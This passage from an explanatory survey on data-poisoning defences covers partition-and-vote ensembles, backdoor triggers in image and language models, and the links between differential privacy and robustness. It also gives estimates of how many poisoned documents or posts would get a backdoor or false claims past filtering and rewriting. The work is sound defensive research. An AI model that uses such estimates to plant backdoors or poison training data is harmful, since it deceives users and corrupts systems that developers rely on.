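Splitting the data into more parts can therefore strengthen the guarantee, but each model then learns from less data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The last column shows how many insertions or deletions the method can withstand and still guarantee correct answers for half the test images.

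| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Models can learn to recognise digits from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 weakened the guarantee, because the models became less accurate and so agreed less often.

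Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried a harder task, with 1.28 million pictures of 1,000 kinds of object. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with a single model to 35.9% when the data was split into three parts and 18.3% when it was split into 16. They used narrower networks for the smaller parts, so training all 16 networks took less time than training the single model, but classifying a picture took about six to eight times as long.

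Voting also resisted more poison than it is guaranteed to. With 16 parts, the guarantee can never cover more than eight pictures. Wang and Feizi put a black square on 32 training pictures and gave them all the same label. The square then triggered that label in 70.3% of tests on the single model and 22.5% of tests on the vote. With 384 poisoned pictures, the rates were 98.3% and 97.3%, so the vote no longer gave much protection.

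Their explanation is that a backdoor needs a certain number of examples to work, and splitting the data leaves each model with fewer. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the same could be true of language models. If each model needed 250 poisoned documents, an attacker who could not choose which part of the data each document went into would need about 250,000 documents to backdoor half of the 1,001 models. This figure is speculative because small models trained on little text may need fewer poisoned documents.

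### A language model trained on a thousandth of the data

If a developer divided Olmo 3's final mix into 1,001 parts, each would have about 5.9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 300 million parameters, a fifth the size of the largest GPT-2 from 2019. Running all 1,001 models for every word would take roughly as much computation as running one model with 300 billion parameters.

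The vote could not make up for what each model had failed to learn. A fact from a single document reaches only one model, and the other 1,000 can outvote it. Even if every model learned perfectly from one mention, a fact would need about 700 mentions to reach half of the parts. Fewer might be enough if the other models guessed many different wrong answers, but the lead would then be small. A fact with 100 mentions can gain at most 100 votes from them, which protects it against at most 50 inserted documents.

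Written answers add another difficulty, because models that agree on the facts may word them differently and so split the vote.

Wang and Feizi estimate the number of parts that preserves accuracy by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples needed to learn the task. For a boiler fault that three people have described, this gives at most three parts. They also cite the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which implies that partition and vote is close to the best possible defence if it uses the learning methods that need the fewest examples. If the conjecture is true, a more sophisticated defence would still face most of this limitation.

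The loss of accuracy is much smaller when attackers can change only labels. In a second version of the method, all the models share what they learn from the unlabelled pictures, and only the labels are split. With the labels split into 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10. For half of the test pictures, it guaranteed a correct answer even if an attacker changed 392 labels. A similar design might suit human feedback, with a developer dividing the raters into groups and training a separate reward model on each group's comparisons. The base model would still have to be free of poison, and Levine and Feizi tested their method only on pictures.

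### Whether privacy also protects against poison

Differential privacy limits the influence of each training sequence, including poisoned ones. But the limit weakens with each poisoned sequence, just as it does for repeated secrets. At ε = 2, the guarantee allows 250 poisoned sequences to multiply the probability of a planted behaviour by up to e⁵⁰⁰, which is too large to offer any protection. To restrict 250 sequences as tightly as ε = 2 restricts one, a developer would need ε = 0.008, far below the values used for the private language models described earlier. Clipping and noise may still hinder a larger attack in practice, but differential privacy does not guarantee that they will.

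The connection also works in the other direction. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, turned robust methods of estimation into private ones. Suppose 1,001 people report how many months a filter lasts, and the median is 12. Moving the median to 13 would take 40 changed reports, and moving it to 24 would take 450. Their procedure counts these changes for every possible answer and then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to

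e^(−ε × number of changes).

With ε = 0.1, the answer 13 is about 2% as likely as 12, and 24 is practically impossible. One person's report can change each count by at most one, so it has little effect on the probabilities. This makes the result private, with a budget of 2ε. The result is also accurate, because a robust method moves far from the truth only if many reports change.

In high dimensions, there are many more wrong answers to choose from, so the procedure needs more data. To estimate the mean of bell-curve data with a spread of 1 in each of d directions to within α, it needs about

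d/α² + d/(αε)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For 8 billion dimensions, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the first term is 800 billion and the second is 80 billion. Privacy adds relatively little here, because estimating the mean so precisely already takes an enormous amount of data. The general procedure can be too slow to run, but Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some problems, including this one.

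They also cite a converse result, that a private method is robust if it almost never fails on clean data. Suppose such a method fails once in a trillion runs and ε is 0.1. Changing 100 data points can multiply that probability by at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the method still fails at most about twice in 100 million runs.

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves that combining privacy and robustness adds error beyond what each one causes separately. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both can be true because they depend on different assumptions about the server.

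Hopkins and colleagues assume that whoever runs the computation is allowed to see the raw data. Suppose 1,000 users each submit a number between 0 and 1, and the honest average is 0.5. A trusted server can reject anything outside that range, average the rest and add noise of about 0.001. Ten attackers who each submit 1, the highest value the server accepts, can raise the average by about 0.005.

If the users don't trust the server, each has to protect their privacy by adding noise of about 1 to their message before sending it. This noise spreads honest messages from well below 0 to well above 1, so a message of 3 no longer looks suspicious. Ten attackers who each send a 3 raise the average by about 0.025, five times as much as before.

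For n participants with m examples each, f of them attackers, Allouah and colleagues proved that the error is at least of the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²,

where G measures how much honest participants' gradients differ. The first term is the cost of privacy and the third is the cost of robustness. The middle term is the extra cost of having both. It is smaller than the first whenever the model has more parameters than there are attackers. For a keyboard model with 10 million parameters and 1,000 attackers, it is 10,000 times smaller. The larger costs come from the dimension and from differences between users, as the survey's fifth premise predicts.

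Some privacy measures directly hinder defences against poisoning. Secure aggregation, for example, prevents the server from looking for outliers among the participants' gradients. But a filter that removes poison also protects privacy, since poison can make other people's data easier to extract.

### Guarantees and attackers' costs

El-Mhamdi and colleagues criticise repairs that come without guarantees. They give the example of automatic translation, where one company corrected its handling of gender-neutral pronouns in Turkish in 2018, but a similar fault appeared in Hungarian in 2021. They also cite a study of YouTube in which searches for "climate change" led to scientific videos, but searches for "climate manipulation" mostly did not. About 15% of each day's Google searches are new, so an auditor who tests common questions may learn little about the unusual ones, let alone about a backdoor's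 trigger.

The usual reply is that security engineers try to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, and seldom prove a system safe. Several imperfect defences together can make attacks this difficult. Graf and colleagues' figures provide a rough test of the argument. Without filters, an attacker would need 250 surviving comments to plant a backdoor with a random-character trigger. With filters, the attacker would need about 6,300 posts, or about 530,000 if the developer also has a language model rewrite every page. That is a large increase from two measures that some developers already use for other reasons.

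The same measures are much less effective against fluent false claims. Rewriting leaves about two-thirds of such claims intact, so an attacker would need only about 9,700 posts to get 250 of them into the corpus. For a product as obscure as the Brightwell filter, far fewer than 250 may be enough.

Making attacks harder works best when defenders can tell which attacks succeed. When spam gets past a filter, users complain, and the developers can improve the filter. A model's developers get no such feedback about a backdoor that hasn't been used.

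For some attacks, the developer can limit the damage without finding the poison. An agent that must ask a person before it runs a downloaded program is less dangerous, whether or not it has a backdoor. This kind of limit does not help someone who asks a poisoned chatbot which water filter removes lead, because the harm comes from the false answer itself.
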